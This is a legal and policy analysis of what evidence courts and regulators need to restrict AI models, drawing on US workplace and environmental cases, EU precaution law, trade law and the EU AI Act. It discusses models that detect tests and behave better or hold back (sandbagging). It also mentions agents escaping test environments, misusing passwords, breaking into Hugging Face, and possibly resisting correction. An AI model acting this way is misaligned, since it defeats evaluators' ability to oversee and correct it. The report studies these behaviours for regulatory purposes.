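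CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* describes a case in which the companies are also being sued for slowing down. The plaintiffs argue that leading developers broke antitrust law by agreeing to coordinate a slowdown. If this suit and the suits to halt development both succeeded, one court could order each company to stop while another barred them from agreeing to stop.

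### Imminence and the sample rule

The sample rule does not require harm to be imminent, so the agency could bar a release over a danger it expected in thirty years. *Brandenburg* does not impose an imminence requirement here because the rule restricts models, not advocacy. If legislators added a last-chance condition, the agency could often meet it before a developer published weights, if it had evidence of a dangerous ability. It could rarely meet the condition for a model accessed through the developer's servers, unless tests showed that the model could copy itself elsewhere or cause irreversible damage before anyone switched it off.

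Standing also makes it far easier for federal courts to stop the agency from restricting too much than to make it restrict enough. A developer whose release the agency has blocked has a certain and present injury, so it can sue at once. A citizen who thinks the agency should have blocked a release would have to show a credible threat of catastrophe, which Wagner failed to do. Even if a citizen showed that, the word "may" in the rule would leave the agency free to do nothing.

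## How large and how well shown a risk must be before an agency may act

An agency that decides to block a model may also have to show that the danger is large enough to justify any rule. The best-known version of this requirement is in workplace-safety law, where the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) must find a *significant risk* before it may limit a hazard. The Supreme Court read that threshold into the governing statute in 1980. A few years earlier, two appeals courts had let the government act on weaker evidence because the possible harm was grave.

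### The benzene case

Benzene is a liquid used in motor fuel and solvents, and breathing enough of it causes leukaemia. In 1971 OSHA limited it to 10 parts per million (ppm) of workplace air, and in 1978 cut the limit to 1 ppm. The oil industry challenged the new limit in court.

OSHA's evidence came mostly from much higher exposures. A government study of two Ohio plants had found at least five times the expected number of leukaemia cases, but OSHA conceded that the study did not show a danger below 25 ppm. Only one study, by Dow Chemical, suggested a danger below 10 ppm. It found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, compared with an expected 0.2. Dow's researchers declined to treat this as proof, partly because the three workers who died had probably worked with other carcinogens.

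OSHA relied on a general policy that assumed no exposure to a carcinogen is safe unless someone proves otherwise. Under that policy, it set each limit at the lowest level industry could meet without ruin. OSHA estimated that its benzene limit would require employers to invest about $266 million in equipment and would reduce the exposure of 35,000 workers.

In *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), five justices rejected OSHA's new exposure limit, and Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the main opinion. The statute allows standards that are "reasonably necessary or appropriate" to make workplaces safe. Stevens observed that safe does not mean risk-free, since people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. OSHA therefore had to find that exposure at 10 ppm posed a significant risk and that a lower limit would reduce it. It had said only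 that the benefits were "likely" to be "appreciable". Stevens also worried that once experts thought a substance probably caused cancer, OSHA's policy would let it demand the strictest achievable limit, however small the exposure. A government list named 2,415 possible workplace carcinogens.

Stevens required the agency to show that a risk is "at least more likely than not" significant. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, he wrote, but a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly inhaling petrol vapour significant. He denied that this requirement was a "mathematical straitjacket". OSHA need not calculate an exact probability or wait for deaths, and it may make cautious assumptions if "a body of reputable scientific thought" supports them. It needs evidence of a risk's size,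 but deciding whether that size is significant is largely a policy choice. Only two other justices joined this part of the opinion, but OSHA has used the one-in-a-thousand figure as a guide ever since.

OSHA may have been closer to that figure than it realised. An industry witness had testified that existing benzene levels would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers, which comes to 15 deaths over a 45-year career, or 1 in 2,000. OSHA refused to rely on the estimate because it thought it too low, even though it might have supported a finding.

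Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting with three others, accused Stevens of inventing the test. The statute told OSHA to ensure, as far as feasible, that "no employee will suffer material impairment of health", and Congress knew that the science was incomplete. Leukaemia can take more than twenty years to appear, and employers had only recently reduced exposures towards 10 ppm, so nobody could expect direct evidence soon. Requiring OSHA to quantify the risk, he argued, would either paralyse the agency or push it to deceive the public with arbitrary numbers. Marshall wrote that the Court had placed the burden of medical uncertainty on the American worker.

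Later events partly supported both men. In 1987 OSHA adopted the 1 ppm limit again, this time with an estimate that lifetime exposure at 10 ppm would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers. OSHA was able to make the finding, as Stevens expected, but workers waited nine years for the protection.

The finding is a threshold requirement and does not determine how strict a rule may be. Justice Lewis Powell would also have required OSHA to show that a rule's costs bore a reasonable relation to its benefits, according to the *Environmental Law Reporter*'s summary, *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst*. The justices took up that question the next term in a case on cotton dust and did not require OSHA to weigh costs against benefits, as *Court upholds OSHA cotton dust exposure standards* reports.

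An agency may also gather information about a risk that it cannot yet call significant. Stevens suggested that OSHA could require medical tests for workers exposed below the legal limit and use the results to check its assumptions. OSHA took a similar approach to cottonseed processing mills. According to a U.S. Department of Justice brief, OSHA found too little evidence of significant risk in 1985 to lower exposure at the mills, but every medical expert recommended monitoring the workers' health. OSHA required the monitoring, and an appeals court upheld the requirement. An AI agency could likewise demand test results and incident reports before it had enough evidence to block anything.

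### When suggestive evidence was enough

From 1955 the Reserve Mining Company flushed waste rock from an iron-ore plant in Silver Bay, Minnesota, into Lake Superior, eventually about 67,000 tons a day. The government argued that the waste contained fibres like those of asbestos. Duluth and several smaller towns took their drinking water from the lake. Doctors knew that workers who inhaled asbestos had higher rates of cancer, but nobody knew whether drinking it was dangerous. After 139 days of trial, a federal judge ordered the plant to stop its discharges immediately, which would have closed it.

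The Eighth Circuit changed the order. In *Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Myron Bright (1975) wrote that the government had not shown any harm to public health so far and that the danger was not imminent, but that it had shown a "potential threat" grave enough to justify an order "on reasonable terms". The court gave the company a reasonable time to move its waste onto land or close, but required it to reduce its air pollution sooner because the evidence of danger from the air pollution was stronger. Resources' *Compromise on taconite* notes that the plant accounted for 12% of the country's iron-ore production.

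A year later, the D.C. Circuit turned this reasoning into a general rule in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health", and EPA had ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in steps over five years. Makers of lead additives argued that EPA had to prove actual harm, or at least that harm was probable, but the court disagreed by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that a hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it, so a statute that refers to danger allows action before any harm occurs.

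Judge J. Skelly Wright, writing for the majority, described danger as a combination of probability and severity. Either "a lesser risk of a greater harm" or a greater risk of a lesser harm can justify a rule, and the required probability falls in proportion to the increase in harm. Suppose a 1-in-100 chance of 1,000 deaths is just enough to justify a rule. If the threshold is a fixed product of probability and deaths, a 1-in-800-million chance of killing eight billion people is also enough. This is the same arithmetic as the *Dennis* formula, and it has the same problem with extinction.

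Wright saw the problem and added in a footnote that the idea "must be confined to reasonable limits". His example was a worst-case nuclear reactor disaster, which the same court had considered so unlikely that regulators needed to give it only minimal attention. He did not say how unlikely a disaster must be to fall outside those limits. The opinion sets a firmer limit on evidence, because it barred EPA from acting on "hunches or wild guesses" but let it draw conclusions from trends, incomplete data and suspected relationships between facts. Nobody seriously disputed that lead is toxic, that people absorb it from the air, or that about 90% of the lead in the air came from cars. The parties disagreed about how much those emissions added to the lead in people's blood. In this report's terms, *Ethyl* concerned a projected hazard, and it is weak authority for acting on a conjectural one.

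Judge Malcolm Wilkey, dissenting, thought EPA had failed even this test. In his view, it had relied on studies that supported its position and rejected others for flaws also present in the studies it relied on, without explaining why. An agency regulating AI would invite the same criticism if it chose among conflicting evaluations of a model without giving reasons. The Supreme Court's 1983 *State Farm* decision requires agencies in general to explain such choices.

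The remedies in both cases were also mild, and neither court approved an immediate and complete stop to the activity on suggestive evidence. Reserve Mining kept operating while it looked for a new site, and refiners could still sell leaded petrol.

### How the wording of a statute decides the case

The lead and benzene decisions conflict less than they seem to, because EPA had expressly found a "significant risk of harm" from lead, the kind of finding OSHA failed to make about benzene. Much of the remaining difference comes from the statutes the judges had to apply.

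| Legal text | Key words | What the government had to show |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace-safety statute | "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for "safe" employment | That a significant risk is more likely than not |
| Clean Air Act, fuel additives | "will endanger" | A significant risk, judged by probability and severity together |
| Clean Air Act, national air standards | "has an adverse effect" | Actual harm, after which the standard may include a safety margin |
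| Federal water-pollution statute | "endangering the health or welfare of persons" | Potential harm, under a plausible but unproved medical theory |
| Reserve Mining's state permit | "material adverse effects" | More than a reasonable medical concern |

The last two rows concern the same waste in the same lake. According to ELR's *United States v. Reserve Mining Co* (1976), the Eighth Circuit upheld fines against the company only because its waste had discoloured the water. The medical concern that justified an order under the federal statute did not prove that the company had breached its permit.

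Congress can also shift the burden of proof to the regulated company. Stevens noted that under the federal pesticide statute, the manufacturer must establish that its product remains safe. Congress could write the sample rule the same way, so the benzene case does not stop it from making AI developers prove safety, although the First Amendment might. The case matters most when a statute merely authorizes an agency to adopt "necessary" or "appropriate" AI safety rules. A court could then infer that the agency must find a significant risk before adopting them.

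### Estimates of an AI catastrophe

An agency seeking such a finding might start with expert estimates, such as the medians of 3% and 0.38% from the 2022 forecasting tournament or the 25% chance of a very bad outcome given by Anthropic's chief executive. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 and found that 38% to 51% of them, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, calculated a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI for a 2022 contest whose organisers had used a range of 7% to 35%.

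Taken at face value, all these figures are large enough to count as significant. Even 0.38% is about 1 in 260, nearly four times Stevens's upper reference point. An agency would therefore find it easier to show that the estimated risk is significant than to show that the estimate is well founded.

Bates's calculation multiplies several uncertain probabilities. Bates warns that averages mislead when the uncertainty spans factors of ten or more, and prefers to say that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. If half of the plausible models of AI development implied a 0.1% risk and the other half implied 10%, for example, the average would be about 5%, though no model implied a risk close to that. An agency could therefore make the same evidence look alarming or reassuring by choosing which summary to publish.

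Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (July 2024) that these probabilities make speculation look more precise than it is. They add that governments have to prioritise among risks and do not worry much about alien invasions, for example. The forecasts are also nearly impossible to check. If one person puts the chance of a disaster at 1% and another at 0.01%, the disaster will probably not happen whichever of them is right, and it would take hundreds of comparable cases to tell who was better calibrated.

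Hickman (2024) replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities are useful even for unique events. Hickman, who works at the forecasting platform Metaculus, argues that numerical forecasts let people see who predicts AI progress accurately. This works well for questions that resolve within months, such as whether a model will pass a particular test, and an agency could use good forecasters for those. Their record is much weaker evidence that they can predict extinction by 2100, because few of the skills involved have been tested in a comparable way.

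Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), the notes to a podcast episode, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor misunderstand Bayesian reasoning. For a Bayesian, a probability expresses how strongly someone believes a claim, so it needs no record of similar events, and anyone making a decision relies on such a probability at least implicitly. This is a fair point about individual decisions, but a court reviewing an agency asks for evidence that other people can examine, which a consistent set of beliefs does not provide.

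Unreliable estimates are not evidence that the risk is small, and they equally undermine any claim to know that restrictions are unnecessary. The result again depends on who bears the burden of proof, and under the benzene decision the agency does.

Expert opinion could still help the agency. Marshall cited a 1972 ruling that well-reasoned expert testimony can count as substantial evidence when no direct evidence is available, provided it is based on what is known. An expert who explained how a tested ability leads to a particular harm might meet that standard, but a survey percentage without reasons would not. Stevens similarly allowed cautious assumptions for "interpreting the data", which requires the agency to have some data.

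The phrase "more likely than not" in the benzene opinion creates a further problem for unlikely catastrophes. Suppose an agency gives a theory of runaway AI a 10% chance of being right, and thinks that if it is right, a model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall risk is 1%, which is significant, but a judge who asked whether the theory was more likely than not to be true would rule against the agency. The opinion does not say whether judges should apply the phrase to the theory or to the significance of the overall risk, so an AI statute should.

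### Capability tests and risk thresholds

A *risk threshold* limits how likely a given level of harm may be. American aviation rules, for example, allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to apply such limits directly. It suggests using a risk threshold to help set a *capability threshold*, a legal trigger based on what a model is shown to be able to do.

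To make that conversion, the agency has to estimate each step between an ability and a disaster. Suppose legislators decide that no release may raise the yearly chance of a biological attack killing a million people by more than one percentage point. If ten people a year would seriously attempt one with the model's help, the limit allows the model to raise each person's chance of success by about 0.1 percentage points. To rule out a larger increase with 95% confidence, testers would need roughly 3,000 participants and no successes, even if they could stage the whole attack safely. If a hundred people would attempt it, the permitted increase falls to 0.01 points and the trial grows to 30,000 participants. A capability threshold expressed as a test score therefore still depends partly on a guess about the number of would-be attackers.

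It is still a better basis for a rule than a bare estimate, because opponents can see the guess and challenge it. In the benzene case, Powell also left open the possibility of findings that rest partly on a general policy, if the agency had adopted that policy properly. An agency could hold hearings on a capability threshold, publish its reasoning, and then apply the threshold to individual models without arguing every step again.

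The tests also have weaknesses. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) examines the first version of Anthropic's safety policy, which the company has since revised. Kasirzadeh asks whether a test is *valid*, meaning it measures the danger it is supposed to measure, and *reliable*, meaning different testers would get consistent results. *Red-teaming*, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, depends on the testers' skill and imagination, so a model that passes may still be dangerous in a situation nobody tried. Kasirzadeh also points out that several models could be dangerous in combination even if each one stays below the threshold.

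*Ethyl* suggests a way to handle the problem of combined models. EPA counted lead from petrol together with lead from food and old paint. The industry wanted petrol lead assessed alone, which the majority compared to measuring only the effect of the fifteenth sleeping pill. An agency regulating AI could likewise consider what a new model adds to the help that would-be attackers already have. The addition would have to be significant, however, so the agency would have a weak case against a model that gave people little information they could not get from models already on sale.

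### Models that suspect a test

Testing also relies on a model behaving the same way in a test as it would elsewhere. If a model could often detect that it was probably being tested, it might behave better than in ordinary use, and its good behaviour in tests would be much harder to interpret.

A clean test result can be weak evidence of safety if the model often suspects it is being tested. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a model would misuse passwords if given the opportunity, and that one test would expose such a model 90% of the time if it suspected nothing. A clean result lowers the 20% to about 2%. Now suppose the model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, and it suspects one 95% of the time. A clean result then lowers the 20% only to about 19%. Evaluators who ran hundreds of cases could learn more by separately examining those in which the model showed no suspicion,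 although it might sometimes suspect a test without showing it.

A bad test result is strong evidence even if the model suspected it was being tested. That suspicion doesn't excuse misusing passwords, and a model that guides an untrained person through a difficult procedure has shown that it can, whatever it believed about the situation. A model that fails to do so might be holding back. Tests therefore help an agency prove danger much more than they help a developer prove safety. This imbalance matters little under the benzene decision, which requires the agency to prove danger. Under the sample rule, the burden is on the developer, who might be unable to meet it with any number of clean results.

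### Incident records

Incidents outside planned behavioural tests avoid some of these problems, because the agency can investigate what a model did. The Hugging Face break-in is good evidence that agents can attack real systems. But an agency can't estimate how often this happens without also knowing how many comparable agents ran without incident, and developers hold most of those records. A company that monitors its agents carefully will find more incidents than a careless one, so counting incidents alone could penalise the safer company.

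Extrapolating from small incidents to large ones is also hard. OSHA had observed deaths at high doses of benzene and had to estimate how many would occur at lower doses. An agency regulating AI has observed limited harm and would have to estimate the chance of harm thousands or millions of times greater. Scientists can debate the shape of the curve between high and low doses of benzene, but nobody has a comparable curve for estimating the risk of mass death from incidents like stolen test answers.

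### Two findings for the sample rule

The sample rule repeats OSHA's mistake by treating every model above 10^26 operations as dangerous until its developer proves otherwise. Koessler and colleagues consider training computation a very imperfect indicator of risk and would use it only to select models for closer examination. If a court required a finding of significant risk before the agency could block one of those models, this one would probably fail:

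> Leading experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at 3% to 25%. The developer has not shown that Model X is free of this risk. Because the possible harm is unlimited, the agency bars the model's release.

The estimates concern AI in general, and nothing connects them to Model X. The second sentence reverses the burden of proof, and the third would support a ban on any model. The agency also does not explain how banning Model X would reduce the danger, though Powell's reading of the workplace statute required a significant reduction as well as a significant risk.

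A finding with a better chance would use test results and state its assumptions:

> In trials with safeguards active, untrained people using Model X completed the hardest testable steps of a weapon-related laboratory procedure in 40% of attempts, compared with 8% for people using search engines or models already on sale. The record covers how reputable specialists infer the remaining steps, how many attackers they assume, and why some disagree. On these assumptions, the agency finds it more likely than not that open release would raise the yearly chance of an attack killing a million Americans by at least 1%, and it considers that risk significant. For six months, it bars publishing the weights or giving unscreened users access, after which it will repeat the trials.

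In a population of about 340 million, that 1% means each American has roughly a 1-in-750 chance of being killed over 45 years if the danger persists, slightly above Stevens's upper reference point. The weakest part of the finding is the step from laboratory results to a yearly probability. A judge who followed Stevens could accept cautious assumptions for that step if reputable specialists supported them, and a judge who followed *Ethyl* would also consider how severe the harm would be. The developer could challenge the assumed number of attackers, or show that the trial participants had more laboratory experience than the agency claimed.

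Today the agency could not make a similar finding about permanent loss of human control. It could report that AI agents had escaped a test environment or misused passwords, which might justify stricter containment. To block a release over the risk of permanent loss of control, it would need evidence that the model could resist correction and spread beyond its developer's reach, but no test or incident has yet shown a system that people could not stop.

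## Precaution with limits: EU law, trade law and the dispute over worst-case rules

Under the benzene decision, an American agency loses if it cannot show that a risk is significant. European regulators start from the *precautionary principle*, which holds that scientific uncertainty alone is no reason to put off protective measures. European judges and trade tribunals have read the principle more narrowly than its critics, who often treat it as permission to ban anything that someone fears. The limits set by these courts and tribunals are more useful for regulating AI than the decision theory behind the principle.

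### Weak and strong precaution

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), a guidance document from the EU's executive body, quotes the best-known version of the principle, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Under this version, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when the environment faces a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This is a weak form of the principle because it does not oblige governments to act, and it still lets them consider the cost of acting.

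The strong form of precaution requires anyone introducing a technology to show first that it is safe. Pethokoukis and Howell (2024), in *Regulating AI*, discuss a version that allows a technology only "if we can guarantee there'll be no harm", or within tested limits that keep harm below a set level. Nobody can give that guarantee, because no test can prove that a drug or an AI model will never hurt anyone. Regulators already approve medicines using roughly the tested-limits approach. The sample rule is close to the strong form, because it bars developers from releasing a model unless they can prove that it poses no unacceptable risk.

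### *Pfizer* and the ban on purely hypothetical risks

In the 1990s many European farmers fed healthy animals low doses of antibiotics to make them grow faster. Pfizer was the world's only producer of one of these drugs, virginiamycin, which is closely related to antibiotics that doctors use against dangerous infections. Scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria in people. In December 1998 the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics as feed additives.

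The evidence for the ban was incomplete. Denmark had acted first, relying on a report that found no acute threat because Danish doctors did not yet use this family of antibiotics. The EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, and considered a full risk assessment impossible until someone measured how much resistance passed from livestock. Denmark then submitted new evidence of transfer from a study on live rats. The committee dismissed the study as adding nothing, but the Council still imposed the ban.

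Pfizer sued, accusing the Council of pursuing "zero risk". In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the Court of First Instance, today's General Court, upheld the ban. According to Segnana's *The Precautionary Principle* (2002), the court held that EU institutions do not need conclusive evidence that a risk is real or serious, but may not take "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". They must first obtain a scientific assessment from independent experts, as thorough as the circumstances allow. Politicians then decide how much risk society should accept. The court also explained in its press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), that a risk means "some probability" that the harm will occur.

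The Council could overrule its scientific committee because elected governments, unlike scientists, carry political responsibility, but its reasons had to meet at least the same scientific standard as the committee's opinion. The judges reviewed the Council's conclusions leniently, looking only for a manifest error, and accepted its reasons partly because antibiotic resistance is almost irreversible once it has spread. *Pfizer* sets stricter requirements for the procedure a regulator must follow before it acts.

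*Pfizer* concerned a projected hazard. Researchers had observed antibiotic resistance around the world and had evidence that it could move from animals to people, but had not proved that patients would be harmed. An AI regulator could rely on the case if testers had measured how much a model helped with a weapon-related procedure and only the final steps of an attack remained unproved. The risk of permanent loss of human control would again be harder to support.

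A companion case about another antibiotic, bacitracin zinc, gives regulators more latitude. The court let the Council ban the drug even though the scientific committee had never given an opinion on it, because research on related antibiotics supported treating the whole class alike. An AI regulator might cite this ruling to defend a rule for every model above a compute threshold. The comparison works for models that share a dangerous ability. It is weaker for models grouped only by compute, because two models trained with the same amount of computation may have little else in common, whereas drugs in one class work in similar ways.

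### What the Commission's guidance adds

The Commission issued its Communication two years before *Pfizer*, and the judges in that case largely endorsed it. The Communication is guidance and does not change the law, but it sets conditions for what a regulator does after deciding to act.

The most important is *proportionality*, which requires a measure to be suitable, necessary and not excessive for its aim. A regulator should look for less restrictive ways to achieve the same protection and should not aim at zero risk. The Commission accepts that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response. The Commission also lets regulators act early against harms that may take decades to appear, because people can reduce such a risk only at the time of exposure. This reasoning resembles the last-chance reading of imminence and has the same weakness when there is little evidence of danger.

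Measures must also be consistent with those in comparable fields where the data are complete. An agency that banned an AI model because it explained a laboratory technique would have to say why it allowed textbooks or specialised software that gave equivalent help.

The regulator must then compare the advantages and disadvantages of acting and of doing nothing, in the short and the long term. The Commission gives public health more weight than economic interests. This priority helps when a company's profits are weighed against patients' lives, as in *Pfizer*, but not when a restriction might itself cause deaths, for example by delaying a medicine.

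Finally, the regulator must continue the research and review the measure as results arrive. The European Commission ties this review to scientific progress and sets no calendar limit, so a measure may last as long as the evidence stays inconclusive and the risk seems too high. The Council called its 1998 ban an interim measure, but EU legislators later extended it to nearly all antibiotic growth promoters from 2006. They had more evidence by then. If science cannot resolve the uncertainty about a hazard, however, a "provisional" rule could stay in force indefinitely. For conjectural AI hazards, a fixed expiry date would be a better safeguard than a promise of review.

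The burden of proof depends on the product. Europe requires prior approval for medicines, pesticides and food additives, so their makers must produce the evidence of safety. For other products, authorities may shift the burden to a producer case by case but not as a general rule, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*. An AI licensing law could require prior approval for general-purpose models too. *Blaise*, a 2019 pesticide case that *Fact or Fiction* analyses, suggests that EU judges would accept such a law. Activists charged with damaging containers of weedkiller argued that the EU's approval system was too lax because it relied on the manufacturer's own tests. The Court of Justice upheld the system because the authorities also had to consider other reliable evidence. In Europe, then, a litigant can use the precautionary principle to challenge a rule for being too weak, which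 the American tests for speech do not allow.

### *EC–Hormones* and theoretical uncertainty

Governments can use safety rules to protect their own producers from foreign competition, so trade treaties limit precaution too. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have agreed to base their food-safety measures on a risk assessment. The EU had banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The United States and Canada complained, and in *EC–Hormones* (1998) the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the ban.

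Science can never provide absolute certainty that a substance will not harm anyone. The Appellate Body agreed with the panel that first heard the case that this "theoretical uncertainty" is not the kind of risk a government must assess. The risk must be ascertainable, or a government could never know or demonstrate that it existed. But the Appellate Body refused to require a minimum magnitude of risk, so trade law is less demanding than the benzene decision about how large a risk must be. Trade law does require a "rational relationship" between the risk assessment and the measure. A government may rely on a respected minority of scientists, or on an assessment from another country.

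It may also consider danger "in the real world where people live and work and die". For hormones, that included misuse by farmers who ignored the dosage rules. By the same reasoning, an AI regulator could consider the danger from users who remove safeguards from published model weights, provided someone had assessed how easily they could do it.

The EU lost because its evidence was too general. Its studies showed that the hormones could cause cancer, but they did not examine the residues in meat from treated cattle. One expert, Dr Lucier, estimated that 110,000 of every million women would get breast cancer, one of them from eating such meat. The Appellate Body noted that this could mean up to 371 cases in the EU's population of 371 million. It still found the estimate insufficient, because Lucier had not studied the residues and the studies that had done so found the hormones safe when farmers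 used them properly.

Expert estimates of extinction risk from AI are also too general when an agency uses them against a particular model. *EC–Hormones* is only an analogy, because the WTO's food rules do not apply to AI, but its requirement of specific evidence is easy to apply to AI.

The food agreement allows provisional measures when the evidence is insufficient for a proper assessment. A government that uses this exception must look for better evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time. The EU did not invoke the exception for the hormone ban.

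### Systemic risk in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main statute on artificial intelligence, imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*. The definition, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers risks that are specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of such models and can spread at scale. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

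"Actual" effects correspond to demonstrated hazards, and "reasonably foreseeable" effects correspond roughly to projected hazards. If judges read the definition alongside *Pfizer*, pure conjecture would fall outside it. Regulators seem to read the definition more broadly. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control among the systemic risks, with cyber offence and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. A containment failure like the one at OpenAI is now a foreseeable form of lost control, but permanent loss of control is much harder to fit within the definition.

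Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the sample rule. The European Commission's *Article 52*, which shows the text in force on 27 July 2026, requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that a model will meet it. The developer may include "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the arguments don't persuade the Commission, the model is still classified as having systemic risk.

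The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. It considers criteria such as the model's measured abilities and number of users. The developer may request reassessment after six months if it has objective, detailed and new reasons, and again six months after each refusal. Article 52 gives no such right to a developer whose model crossed the threshold and whose first arguments failed, even if later experience shows the model is harmless. The Commission can raise the threshold for everyone, but that does not help the developer of one unusually safe model.

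Like the sample rule, the Act makes the developer prove the absence of a risk, but the consequences of failing are much milder. The developer must evaluate the model and reduce its risks. Under Article 55, which SpringLex reproduces, it must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, and it may rely on a code of practice to show compliance. It does not need a licence and can keep selling the model. A crude trigger is easier to defend under the Act because a mistake leads only to some extra testing and paperwork, while under the sample rule the developer could lose the entire product.

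The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models.

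The Commission's harshest power is in Article 93, which lets it ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where "necessary and appropriate". The article requires a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk before the Commission asks for mitigation measures, but it does not repeat that condition for a withdrawal. A court applying proportionality would probably demand at least as much evidence for a withdrawal, since it is the harsher step.

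Developers can challenge the Commission's binding decisions in the General Court within two months, and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges can reconsider the amount of a fine in full. They would probably apply the limited review of *Pfizer* to complex scientific judgments, asking whether the Commission obtained a proper assessment, gave adequate reasons and avoided manifest error. The first judgments are unlikely to come soon, because the powers are new and such cases usually take more than a year.

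Suing does not suspend the decision. Pfizer asked the court to lift the ban during its case. The court's president refused, holding that economic interests could not outweigh public health, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 48/99* (1999). The final judgment came more than three years later. A frontier model would be obsolete after such a delay, so a developer who won would gain little beyond a precedent.

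### Cost-benefit analysis and maximin

European courts leave it to politicians to decide how much risk is acceptable. Decision theorists have proposed rules for making that choice. One is *cost-benefit analysis*, which, for each policy, multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It then selects the policy with the highest total. When nobody knows the probabilities, officials have to invent them, and a calculation of expected deaths can then justify almost any policy.

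*Maximin*, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, does not use probabilities. It is far too cautious for everyday decisions. The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that someone who followed it would turn down a much better job in another city because the plane there might crash.

The law professor Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations from 2009 to 2012, also thinks maximin is usually a very bad rule for regulators. *Maximin* (2020) describes four conditions under which the rule is nevertheless attractive. In two of them it gives the same answer as cost-benefit analysis, because the worst case is either terrible and fairly likely, or unlikely but so terrible that preventing it is still worth the cost. The third involves "fat tails", where extreme outcomes are more probable than under a bell curve. The fourth is Knightian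 uncertainty, where nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.

Conjectural AI hazards fit the fourth condition. For the third and fourth conditions, however, Sunstein warns that maximin becomes hard to defend when avoiding the worst case is very expensive or means giving up very large gains, including unlikely "miracles", the beneficial counterparts of catastrophes. His account therefore supports cheap measures, such as incident reporting or better containment during tests, even when the evidence is weak. It gives much less support to banning a model that might speed up medical research.

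### Maximin for AI and the case against precaution

Tokson argues that maximin is the right approach to AI because its future is uncertain and most experts see a substantial risk of catastrophe. On this view, regulation that reduces a meaningful catastrophic risk is better than waiting until someone can measure the costs and benefits. In the 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, only the top of the range of results supports the claim that most experts see such a risk.

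Tokson's rule is milder than pure maximin. It applies only to "nontrivial" risks, and Tokson accepts that regulation might be unjustified if policymakers thought the uncertain benefits of innovation outweighed the uncertain harms. That concession is sensible, but it requires policymakers to weigh benefits against harms, which maximin was supposed to make unnecessary.

The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, has published some of the main criticism of precaution in AI policy. Its paper *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) argues that the principle can distort regulators' priorities, serve as a pretext for protectionism and stifle innovation. It adds that officials designed their risk-management methods for an earlier kind of AI, and recommends separate rules for specific applications instead of general rules for language models.

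Bronwyn Howell, an AEI fellow, develops the objection in her interview with Pethokoukis. She argues that a regulator who does not know what a model can do may block a benefit as easily as a harm, and that early safety rules can address the wrong danger. When cars were new, a man with a flag had to walk in front of them, because people were thinking of runaway horses. Pedestrians learned to watch the man and were unprepared for fast cars once he was gone. Howell also thinks developers already have strong reasons to avoid harm, and cites a count of only 123 AI incidents in 2023.

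Howell is right that ignorance does not favour either side, but the incident count is weak evidence about catastrophe. Rules for particular applications also miss systems that are still being tested. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were at that stage, so a rule on how hospitals or banks use AI would not have covered them. A narrow rule on containment would have covered them, at a cost small enough to satisfy Sunstein.

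### When regulation has a catastrophic worst case too

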